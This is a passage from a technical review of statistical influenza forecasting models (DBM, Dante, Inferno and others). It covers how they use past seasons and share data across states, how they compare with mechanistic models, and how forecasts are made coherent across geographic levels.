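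The forecaster can carry μ into an unfinished season because μ depends on the week but not on the season. In November 2015, for example, the model could estimate the usual Christmas bump in ILI from 15 earlier Christmases. Those seasons contain so much more data than the new one that the estimate of μ hardly changed as 2015–16 went on. There are no observations yet from which to estimate δ for future weeks, so it mostly adds uncertainty. The size of the noise in δ is partially pooled. It differs between seasons but comes from a common distribution, so past seasons indicate how far a new one is likely to stray.

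This assumes that whatever caused the common departure in past seasons will recur. If people change when they go to the doctor, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, the μ estimated from past seasons will add a bump to the forecast that may no longer occur.

The effect of μ was easy to see in the early forecasts for 2015–16. They allowed for a peak either at the end of December or around mid-February, with a dip in between, because past seasons had followed both patterns.

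### How well DBM forecast

Osthus and colleagues compared DBM with the 14 models in the 2015–16 FluSight challenge and the 30 in the 2016–17 challenge. DBM had the best average logarithmic score in both seasons. In 2015–16 it ranked first on four of the seven targets (onset and ILI two, three and four weeks ahead) and no lower than fourth on any. In 2016–17 it ranked first on two targets (ILI three and four weeks ahead) and no lower than sixth on any.

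The comparison was retrospective but fairer than most, because each week's forecast used the ILI figures that CDC had published by then. DBM therefore did not have the advantage of final data that Bracher and Funk found in the Google comparison. The 2016–17 result is the more convincing of the two because the developers built the model before they had that season's data. Still, the comparison covered only two winters at the national level and used the improper multibin score.

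DBM made at least one very bad forecast by treating provisional data as final. At the end of December 2015, the published figures showed that the season had started in mid-December, and DBM gave that onset week a probability of 100%. A week later, CDC revised the figure for that week to below the baseline. The eventual onset was five weeks later, and the forecast scored −10, the lowest score possible. A test on final data would have missed this failure.

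The rankings also don't show how much μ contributed, because the other entrants differed from DBM in many ways, and some used Wikipedia or Twitter data that DBM did not. An ablation that removed only μ would be more informative. The next section discusses Osthus and Moran's comparison of DBM, a single-place model, with Dante.

### Comparisons with mechanistic models

A mechanistic model, such as the SIR model, represents how infection spreads, while a purely history-based model only looks for patterns in past curves. In *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) ran both kinds in real time during 2016–17, for the nation and the ten regions.

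The mechanistic model was a version of SIR in which transmission depends on humidity and people eventually lose immunity. Data assimilation corrected its estimates each week. The history-based forecast combined two methods. One was the method of analogues, using the three closest stretches. The other averaged whole past seasons, with weights chosen to match the last six weeks. It drew on seasons from all eleven places, giving up to 209 curves from only 19 winters.

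The logarithmic scores below are totals over all weeks and places, and scores closer to zero are better. Errors are given in weeks for the first two targets and as a percentage of the true value for the rest.

| Target | Score, mechanistic | Score, history-based | Error, mechanistic | Error, history-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | −134 | −115 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Peak week | −226 | −226 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
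| Peak intensity | −348 | −311 | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| ILI two weeks ahead | −252 | −288 | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| ILI three weeks ahead | −311 | −322 | 25.1% | 22.8% |
| ILI four weeks ahead | −344 | −340 | 29.0% | 24.9% |

With the one-week-ahead target included, the totals were −1,776 for the mechanistic model and −1,765 for the history-based forecast, a difference of less than 1%. Data from past seasons helped most with forecasting onset and peak height. The mechanistic model gave better probabilities two and three weeks ahead, even though its single best guesses were slightly worse.

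The mechanistic model also needed more manual adjustment. Some regions had such large outbreaks that the model ran out of susceptible people, and the researchers had to add more. When they reran the season without making manual changes along the way, the totals were −1,849 and −1,754. A weighted combination of eight models of both kinds had the best total both times, −1,744 in real time and −1,694 in the rerun.

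This test covered only one season. Its mechanistic model also started from wide parameter ranges instead of learning them from past winters, so the test does not show whether a mechanistic model that used more history would have done better. (A later section covers a test from the same season that added historical data to a mechanistic model.) Brooks and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by replacing the past seasons in their method with SIR curves and changing nothing else. Over 15 seasons, the version with past seasons had a similar or lower average error in most weeks. However, they used final data and let each forecast draw on later seasons as well as earlier ones.

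*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the seasons when the target was influenza-like illness. There was no consistent difference in the more recent seasons, when the target was hospital admissions. One possible reason is that the statistical models lost most of their historical data when the target changed, though the teams and their methods changed too.

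### Seasons that departed from the record

DBM did worst in seasons unlike the others, as expected of a forecast based on history. Osthus and colleagues left out each of the 16 seasons in turn and forecast it from the other 15, which produced 8,064 forecasts. The 95% intervals contained the outcome 89.4% of the time overall, but only 55.6% of the time in 1999–2000. The seasons that differed most from the average of the others were 1998–99, 1999–2000 and 2003–04. Across the other 13 seasons, coverage was 94.6%, almost exactly the intended 95%. The model's intervals were therefore about the right width for a normal season and much too narrow for an unusual one, and a forecaster in November does not know which kind is coming.

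None of these seasons was as unusual as the 2009 pandemic, which the main tests of both DBM and the empirical Bayes method excluded. The empirical Bayes method allowed peaks only from about late December to early March, so it would have given essentially no probability to that year's fall peak. Osthus and colleagues describe DBM as inappropriate for pandemics. They suggest also running a second model to measure how much the new season differs from past ones, so that forecasters can tell when not to trust DBM's forecast.

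The winter of 2020–21, when flu almost disappeared, poses the opposite problem. DBM restricts the SIR parameters so that infections always rise before they fall. It could fit a winter without an epidemic only if δ canceled the SIR curve, and there would have been no basis for forecasting that before the season began.

When flu returned in 2021–22, only six of 23 FluSight models beat a simple baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Twelve did so the next year. The unusual season and the switch to forecasting hospital admissions may each explain part of the poor result in 2021–22.

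The next hard case was the 2024–25 season, when two influenza A viruses circulated together. *Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season* (2025) classes it as a high-severity season. *2024 to 2025 US Influenza Season Sets Record Hospitalization Rate* (Abene, 2025) reports a hospitalization rate of 127.1 per 100,000 people, the highest since 2010–11. CDC's experts had predicted in August 2024 that the combined peak of flu, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus) would be similar to the previous year's or lower, and they kept to that view in later updates, according to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

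Forecasts made during the season did better. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, began in November with models based partly on what was normal for the time of year. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation*, the group soon added regressions that also learned from older flu measures, and in January it added current emergency department visits. Delphi's *season summary 2025* gives its mean WIS as 139.7, against 140.8 for the FluSight ensemble and 128.6 for the best model. Relying on past seasons did not make Delphi less accurate than the ensemble in a record year, but the weekly admissions data would have corrected a forecast that started too low.

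*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports a similar result for Influpaint, which generates whole flu seasons and fills in the weeks that have not happened yet. Influpaint ranked ninth of 17 models in 2022–23, when its 50% intervals contained the outcome only 36% of the time, and was among the top models in 2024–25. Its developers improved the method between those seasons, so the better rank does not show that the record season was easy to forecast from history.

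In 2025–26 the weekly hospitalization rate had its second-highest peak on record, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026). More than 90% of the influenza A(H3N2) viruses that CDC analyzed in detail belonged to one branch, subclade K. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the three diseases' combined peak was within the expected range but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

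Both seasons were unusual in size but not in timing. The 2025–26 season peaked in the last week of December, as had six of the 16 seasons in the DBM study. The combined peak of 2024–25 came in February, like many of the later flu peaks in that study. A forecaster who relied on past seasons would have had a reasonable idea of when these peaks would come but would have underestimated their height.

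### Analogues from other diseases and from simulations

A new disease has no past seasons, but forecasters can use analogues from other places instead. Murph and colleagues describe a COVID-19 method that drew on 61 regions of the world but could start forecasting only after 150 days of data.

The synthetic method of analogues replaces the historical record with simulated outbreaks. These are SIR curves for diseases in which one case initially leads to between 1.1 and 19 others. Some curves are joined into several waves, and noise is added. The simulations provide 18,387 short stretches. To make a forecast, the method compares the latest five weeks with each stretch, keeps the closest 4,422 and takes the median of what followed. It matches week-to-week changes instead of levels, so a small outbreak can serve as an analogue for a large one. It bases the range of uncertainty on its recent errors.

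Murph and colleagues tested their method on weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023, using the data available at each date. It had a lower average absolute error than 78% of the models that teams submitted in real time, and a lower weighted interval score (WIS) than 76%. It also beat at least half of the ten best models. They caution against reading this as a victory, since they developed the method afterward, without the pressure of a pandemic, and could see how well it did on real data as they worked.

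In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of neural network on real outbreaks of other respiratory diseases, on simulated outbreaks, or on both. They then used the networks to forecast COVID-19 cases, without having included any COVID-19 data in training. Networks trained on simulations forecast better than those trained on real outbreaks, and networks trained on both forecast best.

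The simulated set was larger, but its advantage remained when the researchers gave each network the same number of examples. They then trained a separate program to tell real respiratory data from simulated data. When they ran it on COVID-19 data, it classified more than 90% of the examples as simulated. So the past respiratory data did not look much like COVID-19, while the simulations covered a wider range of outbreaks, including some that did.

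Even the network trained only on real history had a WIS 23% lower than a forecast of no change. The best network, which used both real and simulated data and forecast each virus variant separately, had a WIS 37% lower. These figures are probably optimistic, because the test used final case counts, the variant data would have arrived too late for real-time use, and the researchers built the simulator after seeing how COVID-19 behaved.

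Simulated outbreaks can also help a forecaster decide which models to trust. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* presents epiFFORMA, which uses simulations to learn how well each model does on different kinds of curve and weights the models' forecasts accordingly. It was more accurate than a plain average of the same models' forecasts for several past and current diseases.

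## Splitting a flu curve into common, local and seasonal parts

DBM learns from past winters but forecasts each place separately. Osthus and Moran's model, Dante, fits all the states together, so its November forecast for Montana also uses this season's figures from Maine and Texas. It splits each state's flu curve into parts and assumes that some parts are the same across states or seasons. The model doesn't include distances, borders or commuter counts.

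### How noisy each state is

Dante distinguishes the share of visits that a state reports as influenza-like illness (ILI), y, from the true share, θ. The reported share varies randomly around the true one:

y ~ Beta(λθ, λ(1 − θ))

A Beta distribution produces values between 0 and 1. This one has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(1 + λ), the same variance as a share measured in 1 + λ randomly chosen patients, so λ works roughly like a sample size. If the true share is 3%, the reported share has a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points when λ is 1,000 and 0.17 when λ is 10,000.

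Each state has its own λ, which the model estimates from how much the state's figures jump around, partially pooling the estimates across states. Osthus and Moran did not set λ from the number of patients, which ranges from under 1,000 a week in the US Virgin Islands to almost 100,000 in Virginia, because they did not know the form of the relationship and because nobody has next month's patient counts when making a forecast. Even though the model never used patient numbers, its estimates of λ fell close to a straight line when they plotted them against those numbers on logarithmic scales. That suggests λ mostly measures real sampling noise.

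The value of λ affects how much of a change in ILI the model treats as noise. If ILI jumps from 2% to 3% in one week, the model will treat most of the jump as real in Virginia but much of it as noise in the Virgin Islands.

### Four curves that add up

On the logit scale, the true share in state r, season s and week t is the sum of four terms:

logit(θ<sub>r,s,t</sub>) = all<sub>t</sub> + state<sub>r,t</sub> + season<sub>s,t</sub> + interaction<sub>r,s,t</sub>

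- The **common term** is the typical flu curve, the same for every state and season.
- The **state term** is a state's usual departure from that curve. It is above zero for Alabama, which tends to have high ILI, and below zero for Iowa.
- The **season term** is a winter's departure from the typical curve, the same in every state. It is low for the mild 2015–16 season and high for the severe 2017–18 season.
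- The **interaction term** is whatever remains for one state in one season.

Here is one week for a state with high ILI in a bad season:

| Terms included | Sum | ILI |
|---|---|---|
| Common (−3.5) | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| + state (+0.4) | −3.1 | 4.3% |
| + season (+0.3) | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| + interaction (−0.2) | −3.0 | 4.7% |

Because the terms add up on the logit scale, the same season term has a different effect in percentage points from state to state. Montana's average ILI is about a fifth of the national average, so its state term is about −1.6. In a week when a season term of +0.3 would raise ILI from 3% to 4% in a state at the national average, it would raise Montana's from 0.6% to 0.8%. Both increases are about a third. Forecasters therefore don't have to rescale another state's figures before using them.

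In late November, the model can estimate Montana's state term from Montana's earlier winters, the season term from every state's data so far that season, and the common term from all the data. Osthus and Moran also included Florida in the model even though it had no ILI data, so its curve has to come from what the other states have in common.

Dante does not account for which states are near each other. The season term is the same everywhere, and the interaction terms of different states are not linked, so Idaho's figures are no more useful than Maine's for forecasting flu in Montana. The state terms can capture a regular delay, such as flu reaching Nevada before Maine every year. But if a wave is moving east unusually fast this year, the model cannot use its early arrival in one state to adjust the forecast for the next. Sharing data across states therefore improves Dante's estimates but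 provides little early warning of an approaching wave.

The model also has data from only eight seasons, 2010–11 to 2017–18. It therefore has just eight season curves for estimating how much one winter can differ from another, compared with more than 50 state curves.

### Random walks in two directions

Each of the four terms is a random walk, meaning that its value in one week equals its value in a neighboring week plus a random step. This keeps the curves fairly smooth but otherwise lets the data determine their shape.

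The common and state terms run forward from October. Past seasons include data for every week of the year, so the model never has to extrapolate these terms.

The season and interaction terms must be extended into weeks that nobody has observed, and a forward walk becomes less certain each week. Suppose the weekly step has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 25 weeks of the season remain. By late May the walk's standard deviation would be 0.5, enough to multiply or divide ILI by about 1.6, even though late May is one of the easiest times of the year to forecast. Dante therefore runs these two terms backward from the last week of the season, as DBM does with its departures. If the final value were known exactly, the standard deviation halfway through would be 0.25 instead of 0.35, and it would then shrink to zero by the last week. Osthus and Moran describe this as turning extrapolation into interpolation.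 In practice the final value is somewhat uncertain.

The interaction term has a separate value for every state, season and week, so without a further restriction it could fit any set of ILI data perfectly and be useless for forecasting. Only data from the same state and season directly inform each value, and for the current season most of those data do not exist yet. As in DBM, the model therefore multiplies the term by a factor α between 0 and 1 at each step backward from the end of the season, with α estimated for each state. The expected value k weeks before the end is α<sup>k</sup> times the expected value at the end. With α at 0.9, only 12% is left after 20 weeks. Because the term is pulled toward zero, the other three terms determine most of the forecast. Osthus and Moran found that this pull kept the forecast intervals from becoming too wide.

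They call their choices of prior distributions pragmatic and say that a systematic search might find better ones.

### Dante against DBM

Osthus and Moran compared the two models on six seasons, 2012–13 to 2017–18. DBM was a strong baseline because it had placed fourth of 29 models in FluSight's 2017–18 national and regional challenge. Skill is again the average probability a model gave to the outcome. Multibin skill, unlike proper skill, also counts the probability given to nearby values.

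| | States | Regions | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multibin skill, Dante | 0.372 | 0.413 | 0.439 |
| Multibin skill, DBM | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.426 |
| Proper skill, Dante | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Proper skill, DBM | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| Mean squared error, Dante | 3.164 | 2.441 | 1.921 |
| Mean squared error, DBM | 3.390 | 2.674 | 2.244 |

Dante's multibin skill was about 10% higher for states, 8% higher for regions and 3% higher for the nation, as expected if sharing helps most where local data are noisiest. The proper score gives the same ranking, so the advantage does not depend on the flawed multibin rule. The squared errors show the opposite pattern, with the largest relative gain for the nation, but they are hard to interpret because they combine errors in weeks with errors in percentage points.

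Dante had the higher skill for state forecasts in all six seasons. If the two models were equally good and the seasons independent, the chance of Dante leading in all six would be 1 in 64. Its lead in every season is better evidence than its lead in 50 of 53 individual states, because the states' results in any one season are closely related.

Dante's lead over DBM was largest for forecasts one week ahead. DBM had higher skill for national onset and regional peak intensity, and for the nation as a whole in 2017–18. Dante beat DBM less consistently on single best guesses than on probabilities. Osthus and Moran found that DBM had lower squared error for peak intensity in both states and regions, and for states overall in two of the six seasons.

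The average skill also hides differences in how the multibin rule affects each state. Dante's short-term skill was generally much higher in Montana than in Alabama, even though Montana has a small population. The rule counts every value within half a percentage point of the truth as correct, and Montana's ILI is so low that this can cover most of the plausible range.

Like DBM, Dante did badly when a season was unlike past seasons. The 2015–16 season peaked unusually late, and early that winter Dante gave almost no probability to the correct onset week. In 2016–17 Montana had an early and very weak peak, but Dante kept giving some probability to a later and higher one until the season was nearly over.

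### The 2018–19 challenge

Dante then won both parts of the real-time 2018–19 FluSight challenge, against 32 other models for the nation and regions and 13 others for the states. It did not model transmission and used only ILI data, while many competitors simulated the spread of infection or added Google searches. Osthus and Moran suggest that those additions may not match reality. For example, a single SIR curve is the wrong shape for a winter in which several strains circulate.

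Dante's weakest result was for peak timing in the nation and regions, where it placed ninth, though it placed first for peak timing in the states. The national and regional ranking is based on only eleven peaks, all from one winter, so it may not mean much.

Dante's overall wins also come from only one winter. They show that a model that shares information across states can be among the best, but we can't tell why Dante won because it differed from the other teams' models in too many ways.

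### How much of the gain came from sharing

Similarly, the comparison with DBM doesn't isolate the effect of geographic sharing. DBM builds each season around an SIR curve, which Dante doesn't use. DBM also fits regional and national data directly, while Dante adds up its state forecasts. Either difference could have produced some of the gain. To isolate geographic sharing, Osthus and Moran would have had to compare Dante with a version that differed only in giving each state its own season term.

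The test conditions were also easier than real forecasting. For each season, both models trained on all the other seasons, so a forecast for 2012–13 used data from five later ones. A forecaster at the time would have had only two earlier seasons of state data. Both models had this advantage, but it may have helped Dante more, because Dante has to learn the whole shape of a season from data, whereas DBM starts with an SIR curve.

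Both models also used final ILI figures, because records of revisions to state figures begin only in 2017–18. The comparison is still fair, but both models look better than they would have in real time. Dante's entry in the 2018–19 challenge modeled revisions, so its win did not depend on having final figures.

Another weakness is that Dante's 90% intervals for short-term targets were less reliable for larger areas. They contained the outcome about 90% of the time for states, but less often for regions and least often for the nation. Coverage also fell for forecasts further ahead, and it was best after the peak, when forecasts matter least. Dante's intervals were narrower than DBM's at every level, which Osthus and Moran count as an advantage, but the national intervals were narrower partly because they understated the uncertainty.

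A likely cause is that the states' errors are more alike than the model assumes. If 50 equally large states have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, that standard deviation rises to 0.46. The season term is meant to capture what the states have in common, but anything it misses goes into interaction terms that the model treats as independent. These terms largely cancel out when the model adds up the states.

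Osthus and Moran do not expect Dante to be much use in a new outbreak, which has no past seasons for learning the common and state terms. They suggest that replacing the common term with something like the infectious curve of an SIR model might help.

### Inferno, a version without the links between states

The closest thing to a test of geographic sharing came from an attempt to make Dante faster. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, simplified the model and fitted it to each place separately. Inferno keeps the Beta distribution and describes each season as a typical curve for that place plus a departure:

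logit(θ<sub>s,t</sub>) = γ<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>s,t</sub>

Inferno estimates the typical curve γ by smoothing the place's past seasons with a three-week moving average, adding back the usual holiday jumps that the smoothing removes, and averaging the seasons on the logit scale. The departures δ come from a multivariate normal distribution in which nearby weeks have similar values. Inferno thus shares information across seasons, as DBM does, but not across states.

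Osthus ran Inferno on the 2018–19 season with the data available each week. It would have come second to Dante in both parts of the challenge. For the nation and regions, its multibin skill was 94% of Dante's. These are the two models' ranks by target, counting Inferno as an extra entrant:

| Target | Nation and regions, Dante | Nation and regions, Inferno | States, Dante | States, Inferno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
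| One week ahead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two weeks ahead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three weeks ahead | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Peak intensity | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Peak week | 8 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Onset | 1 | 5 | – | – |

(On the proper score, Dante would still have won the national and regional challenge but come second for the states.)

The two models did about equally well on short-term forecasts, and Dante did better on every target for the season as a whole. That would make sense if other states' data mainly help by showing what kind of season it is. But Inferno's short-term results for states were unusually good that year. In the previous five seasons, when both models trained only on earlier winters, Inferno did slightly worse than Dante on most targets.

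Osthus gives two possible reasons for the gap. Dante links the states and models data revisions, and Inferno does neither. In the comparison over the five earlier seasons, both models used final data, so revisions could not matter, but Inferno was still behind by a similar margin for most targets. This suggests that the links between states explain the gap, but Inferno also fixes most of its parameters in advance instead of estimating them along with the forecast. If this made it less accurate, sharing accounts for less than the full 6% difference in skill.

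Osthus calculated that a six percent loss would have moved the average FluSight entrant down about one place in the rankings, and a top-ten entrant almost three. But Dante took nearly two hours to produce its forecasts, while Inferno took two minutes or less with one processor per place, so a team that has to forecast thousands of counties might well accept the loss.

The 6% figure also applies to the nation and regions, where a model without shared information is at the least disadvantage. National ILI is already an average over all the states, so a model fitted to it in a sense uses every state's data. A figure for small states would better show whether a state like Montana gains from sharing.

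### Hierarchical models of hospital admissions

*Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2024) used the long ILI series to help forecast hospital admissions, which had few past seasons of data. It first forecast ILI with a model like DBM, in which the curves of different seasons come from a common distribution. In the best version, the basic curve is an asymmetric bell, which can rise and fall at different speeds, instead of an SIR curve. A regression then predicts admissions from the ILI forecast, its square and the previous week's admissions.

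Their simulation study includes something close to the ablation that was missing for DBM, running the model with and without its departures from the basic curve, mainly a weekly pattern common to all seasons. The study used simulated admissions and real national ILI from 12 seasons, leaving out each season in turn. Including the departures raised the share of outcomes that fell within the 95% intervals from 71% to 91%, and from 51% to 78% for the SIR version. The weighted interval score (WIS) improved for both curves, and the best model did especially well on forecasts made just before Christmas. This is fairly direct evidence that a pattern learned from past seasons helps, though removing the departures also took away the model's flexibility to follow the current season.

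Wadsworth and Niemi fitted each state separately, mainly because teams had only a few hours between the release of new data and the deadline. In their test against 20 FluSight models on the 2023–24 season, their model still ranked ahead of all but one. That model, UGA_flucast-INFLAenza, was listed as spatial, and they take this as a hint that linking states would improve their own.

The hint is weak, because the two models differ in other ways and the ranking depends on the score. Wadsworth and Niemi compared the forecasts both models made and found that INFLAenza was about 7% better when they scored the logarithms of the counts, but their own model was about 23% better on the ordinary WIS. The ordinary score depends mostly on large states, while the logarithmic one gives small states similar weight. A spatial model that mainly helped small states would produce this pattern. Consistent with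 this, Montana was one of the places where the separately fitted model did poorly compared with most others. In May 2026, CDC (2026) still listed INFLAenza among the models contributing national forecasts.

In England, forecasters had a different reason to share across places. Flu had almost disappeared for two winters, and the daily hospital reports they used began only in December 2021, so there were no comparable past seasons to learn from. Mellor, Christie and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models*, describe the model that the UK Health Security Agency used in 2022–23. Like Dante, it adds up several curves, this time for the logarithm of daily admissions in each of 44 areas:

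log(admissions) = national trend + local trend + local level + weekday and regional effects + log(population)

The model fits smooth curves to the last nine weeks of data and extends the latest growth rate for two more weeks. The forecast for an area with few admissions can follow the national trend until the area's own data differ from it. The model uses a map only to make the constant local levels of neighboring areas similar, and Mellor and colleagues did not expect the choice of map to affect the forecasts much.

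The model beat two standard time-series methods, ARIMA and Prophet, for local areas, regions and the nation. Both were fitted to each place separately, but they also handle trends differently, so this is another comparison that does not isolate the effect of sharing. In sensitivity tests, accuracy depended more on the flexibility of the national trend, which all areas share, than on any other setting. The shared trend therefore matters a good deal to the forecasts, but measuring how much it improves them would require a version of the model without it.

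## Forecasts for states, regions and the nation together

A team that fits a separate model to each state, each region and the nation can easily end up with forecasts that cannot all be right. Suppose a region consisted only of Colorado, Utah and Montana, which have roughly 6, 3 and 1 million people. Their population weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A team forecasts that influenza-like illness (ILI) next week will be 3% in Colorado, 4% in Utah and 1% in Montana. Those forecasts imply a regional figure of

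0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1%

But the team's separate regional model forecasts 3.8%. At least one of the four forecasts must be wrong. If the regional forecast is right and the whole error is in Montana, ILI there must be 8% instead of the forecast 1%.

The four forecasts are not coherent, because the regional one is not the weighted average of the other three. For hospital admissions every weight is 1, because the national count is the sum of the state counts. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* (Gibson, Moran and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to probabilities. A coherent forecast gives zero probability to any combination of values in which the regional or national value differs from the weighted sum of the state values. Checking this requires a joint forecast, which gives the probability of each combination of state values.

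### Adding up the states

Dante's forecasts are coherent because it forecasts only the states directly and combines those forecasts for regions and the nation, which is called bottom-up aggregation. The fitted model produces many random draws, each a possible future for all the states at once. Within each draw, Osthus and Moran take the population-weighted average of the states in a region or in the whole country. The averages from all the draws make up the regional or national forecast.

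Here are five invented draws for the three states:

| Draw | Colorado | Utah | Montana | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4.7% |

The state medians are 3%, 4% and 1%, and their weighted average is 3.1%, but the region's median is 3.4%. The gap is larger at the extremes, where averaging the states' lowest values gives 2.2% and averaging their highest gives 5.6%, while the region's draws range only from 3.1% to 4.7%. Utah tends to be high in the draws where Colorado is low, so the two partly cancel out. Averaging the states' quantiles gives the region's quantiles only if all the states are high in the same draws.

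FluSight teams now submit quantiles for each state, but these aren't enough to calculate the correct national quantiles, which also depend on how likely the states are to have high values at the same time. Dante's draws contain that information.

Each draw covers the rest of the season, so the forecaster can also use it to find the region's peak. Separate forecasts of the states' peaks would not be enough. If Colorado peaks at 6% in December and Utah at 6% in February, the percentage for the two states combined never reaches 6%.

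Adding up also makes forecasts much sharper for larger areas. Dante's 90% intervals for the nation three weeks ahead were 1.4 percentage points wide, about as wide as its intervals for regions one week ahead. Its intervals for regions three weeks ahead were 2.1 points wide, about as wide as those for states one week ahead. Osthus and Moran describe this as losing about two weeks of sharpness with each step down to smaller areas, though some of the apparent sharpness at the national level is overconfidence.

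### Adjusting finished forecasts

Many models don't produce joint draws. Gibson and colleagues developed a method that makes finished forecasts coherent without changing the model or needing any record of its past accuracy. It replaces the original forecasts with the closest set that adds up, where "closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. This is a projection:

ŷ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀỹ

Here ỹ is the list of original forecasts and ŷ is the adjusted list. X is a table that turns values for the parts into values for the whole and the parts. In the example, its first row is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, and each row below copies one state's value.

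With a single total, the calculation is short. The regional forecast is 0.7 percentage points above the weighted sum of the state forecasts. Dividing 0.7 by one plus the sum of the squared weights (1.46) gives 0.48. The regional forecast falls by 0.48 points, from 3.8% to 3.32%, and each state's forecast rises by 0.48 times its weight. Colorado goes from 3% to 3.29%, Utah from 4% to 4.14% and Montana from 1% to 1.05%, so the weighted sum of the state forecasts now equals the regional forecast.

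The true values always add up too, so moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set can never increase the total squared error. As with shrinkage, the error for a single place can still increase. Gibson and colleagues give an example with two regions of equal size, each forecast at 0.5%, and a national forecast of 1%. If the truth is 1% everywhere, the projection changes all three forecasts to 0.67%. The average squared error falls from 0.167 to 0.111, but the national forecast, which was correct, is now too low.

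The guarantee also doesn't cover the scores FluSight used. When Gibson and colleagues simulated draws around these three forecasts, the projection lowered the squared error in every draw. But the probability assigned to the correct bins fell from 0.32 to 0, because the projection moved the national forecasts out of the correct bin and didn't move the regional ones far enough to reach it.

For real probability forecasts, the method takes a draw from each place's forecast, projects the set, and repeats. Gibson and colleagues tried four versions. The draws were either paired at random or sorted first, so that low regional values went with low national ones. The projection either treated all places equally or took their populations into account. They tested these on forecasts that teams had submitted to FluSight for the nation and the ten regions, one to four weeks ahead, in the three seasons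 from 2016–17 to 2018–19. There were 83 combinations of a model and a season. The table shows what share of them improved, on the proper score that counts only the exact bin and on the improper multibin score:

| Method | Improved, exact bin | Improved, multibin |
|---|---|---|
| Population weights, random pairing | 79% | 53% |
| Equal weights, random pairing | 64% | 65% |
| Equal weights, sorted pairing | 51% | 90% |
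| Population weights, sorted pairing | 31% | 57% |
| Bottom-up | 39% | 59% |

The version that did best on the proper score raised average skill by only 0.002. For comparison, Dante's proper skill for regions was 0.073 in its own test. Gibson and colleagues calculated that a gain of 0.002 would have moved three of the 33 models in the 2018–19 challenge up one place. The median gain was about twice as large for forecasts one week ahead as for forecasts four weeks ahead.

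Only the regional forecasts improved, with a median change in skill of +0.0028, compared with −0.0008 for the national forecasts. The method also made the regional forecasts wider and the national ones narrower. Because the proper score penalizes overconfidence heavily, some of the regional gain may come from the extra width rather than from information in the other places' forecasts. The models that got worse had wider forecasts than average to begin with, which fits this explanation. Widening each regional forecast as much as the method did, but without projecting it, would show how much of the gain comes from width alone.

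In the bottom-up row, any change in a model's score must come from its national forecast, because bottom-up aggregation leaves the regional forecasts unchanged. On the proper score, 61% of the models did not improve, which suggests that their direct national forecasts were usually at least as good as the sum of their regional ones. This result may depend on how the regional draws are combined, since treating them as independent would make the national forecast too narrow.

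### At what level to fit a model

Small areas have noisy data, but a larger area may average over places that are not alike. Suppose flu accounts for 3% of emergency department visits in some area. The reported weekly share has a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points if the area has 5,000 visits a week, and 1.2 points if it has 200. If the area's true share typically differs from the state's by 0.8 points, the area's own figure is the better guide to its current level with 5,000 visits, and the state's figure is better with 200.

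Noise in the small series matters less when forecasting the total, because much of it cancels out in the sum. Fitting the small series lets the model treat unlike groups differently, but it also gives the model more to estimate from sparse data.

In *Probabilistic forecasting in infectious disease epidemiology*, Held, Meyer and Bracher (2017) forecast weekly cases of norovirus, which causes vomiting and diarrhea, in Berlin. They divided the case counts by the city's 12 districts and six age groups, which makes 72 series. The model predicts each series from a seasonal background and the previous week's cases in all 72. It gives more weight to cases in nearby districts and in age groups that have more contact with the one being predicted. Meyer (2017) describes the model in *Social contact data in endemic-epidemic models and probabilistic forecasting with surveillance*. Held and colleagues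 fitted their models to four seasons and tested them on a fifth, 2015–16.

Over the five seasons the city had about 16,400 reported cases, or 63 a week, which is less than one per series. Even with data this sparse, Osthus and Moran report that models fitted to the finest groups and then added up generally predicted better than models fitted directly to totals, and their forecasts were sharper. The noise in the small series evidently hurt accuracy less than averaging over unlike groups would have. But the study covers only one city and one test season.

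Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, report rates that differed widely by age, averaging 346 cases per 100,000 a year among children under five, 24 among those aged 5 to 14 and 251 among people over 64. They added up the cases across districts and compared four versions of the model that differed only in how infection passed between age groups. The version with no mixing between age groups forecast the test season best, with an average logarithmic score of 2.385 (lower is better). A version based on a survey of social contacts scored 2.399, or 2.391 when the model could adjust the strength of the mixing. The version that assumed equal mixing between all ages did worst, at 2.420.

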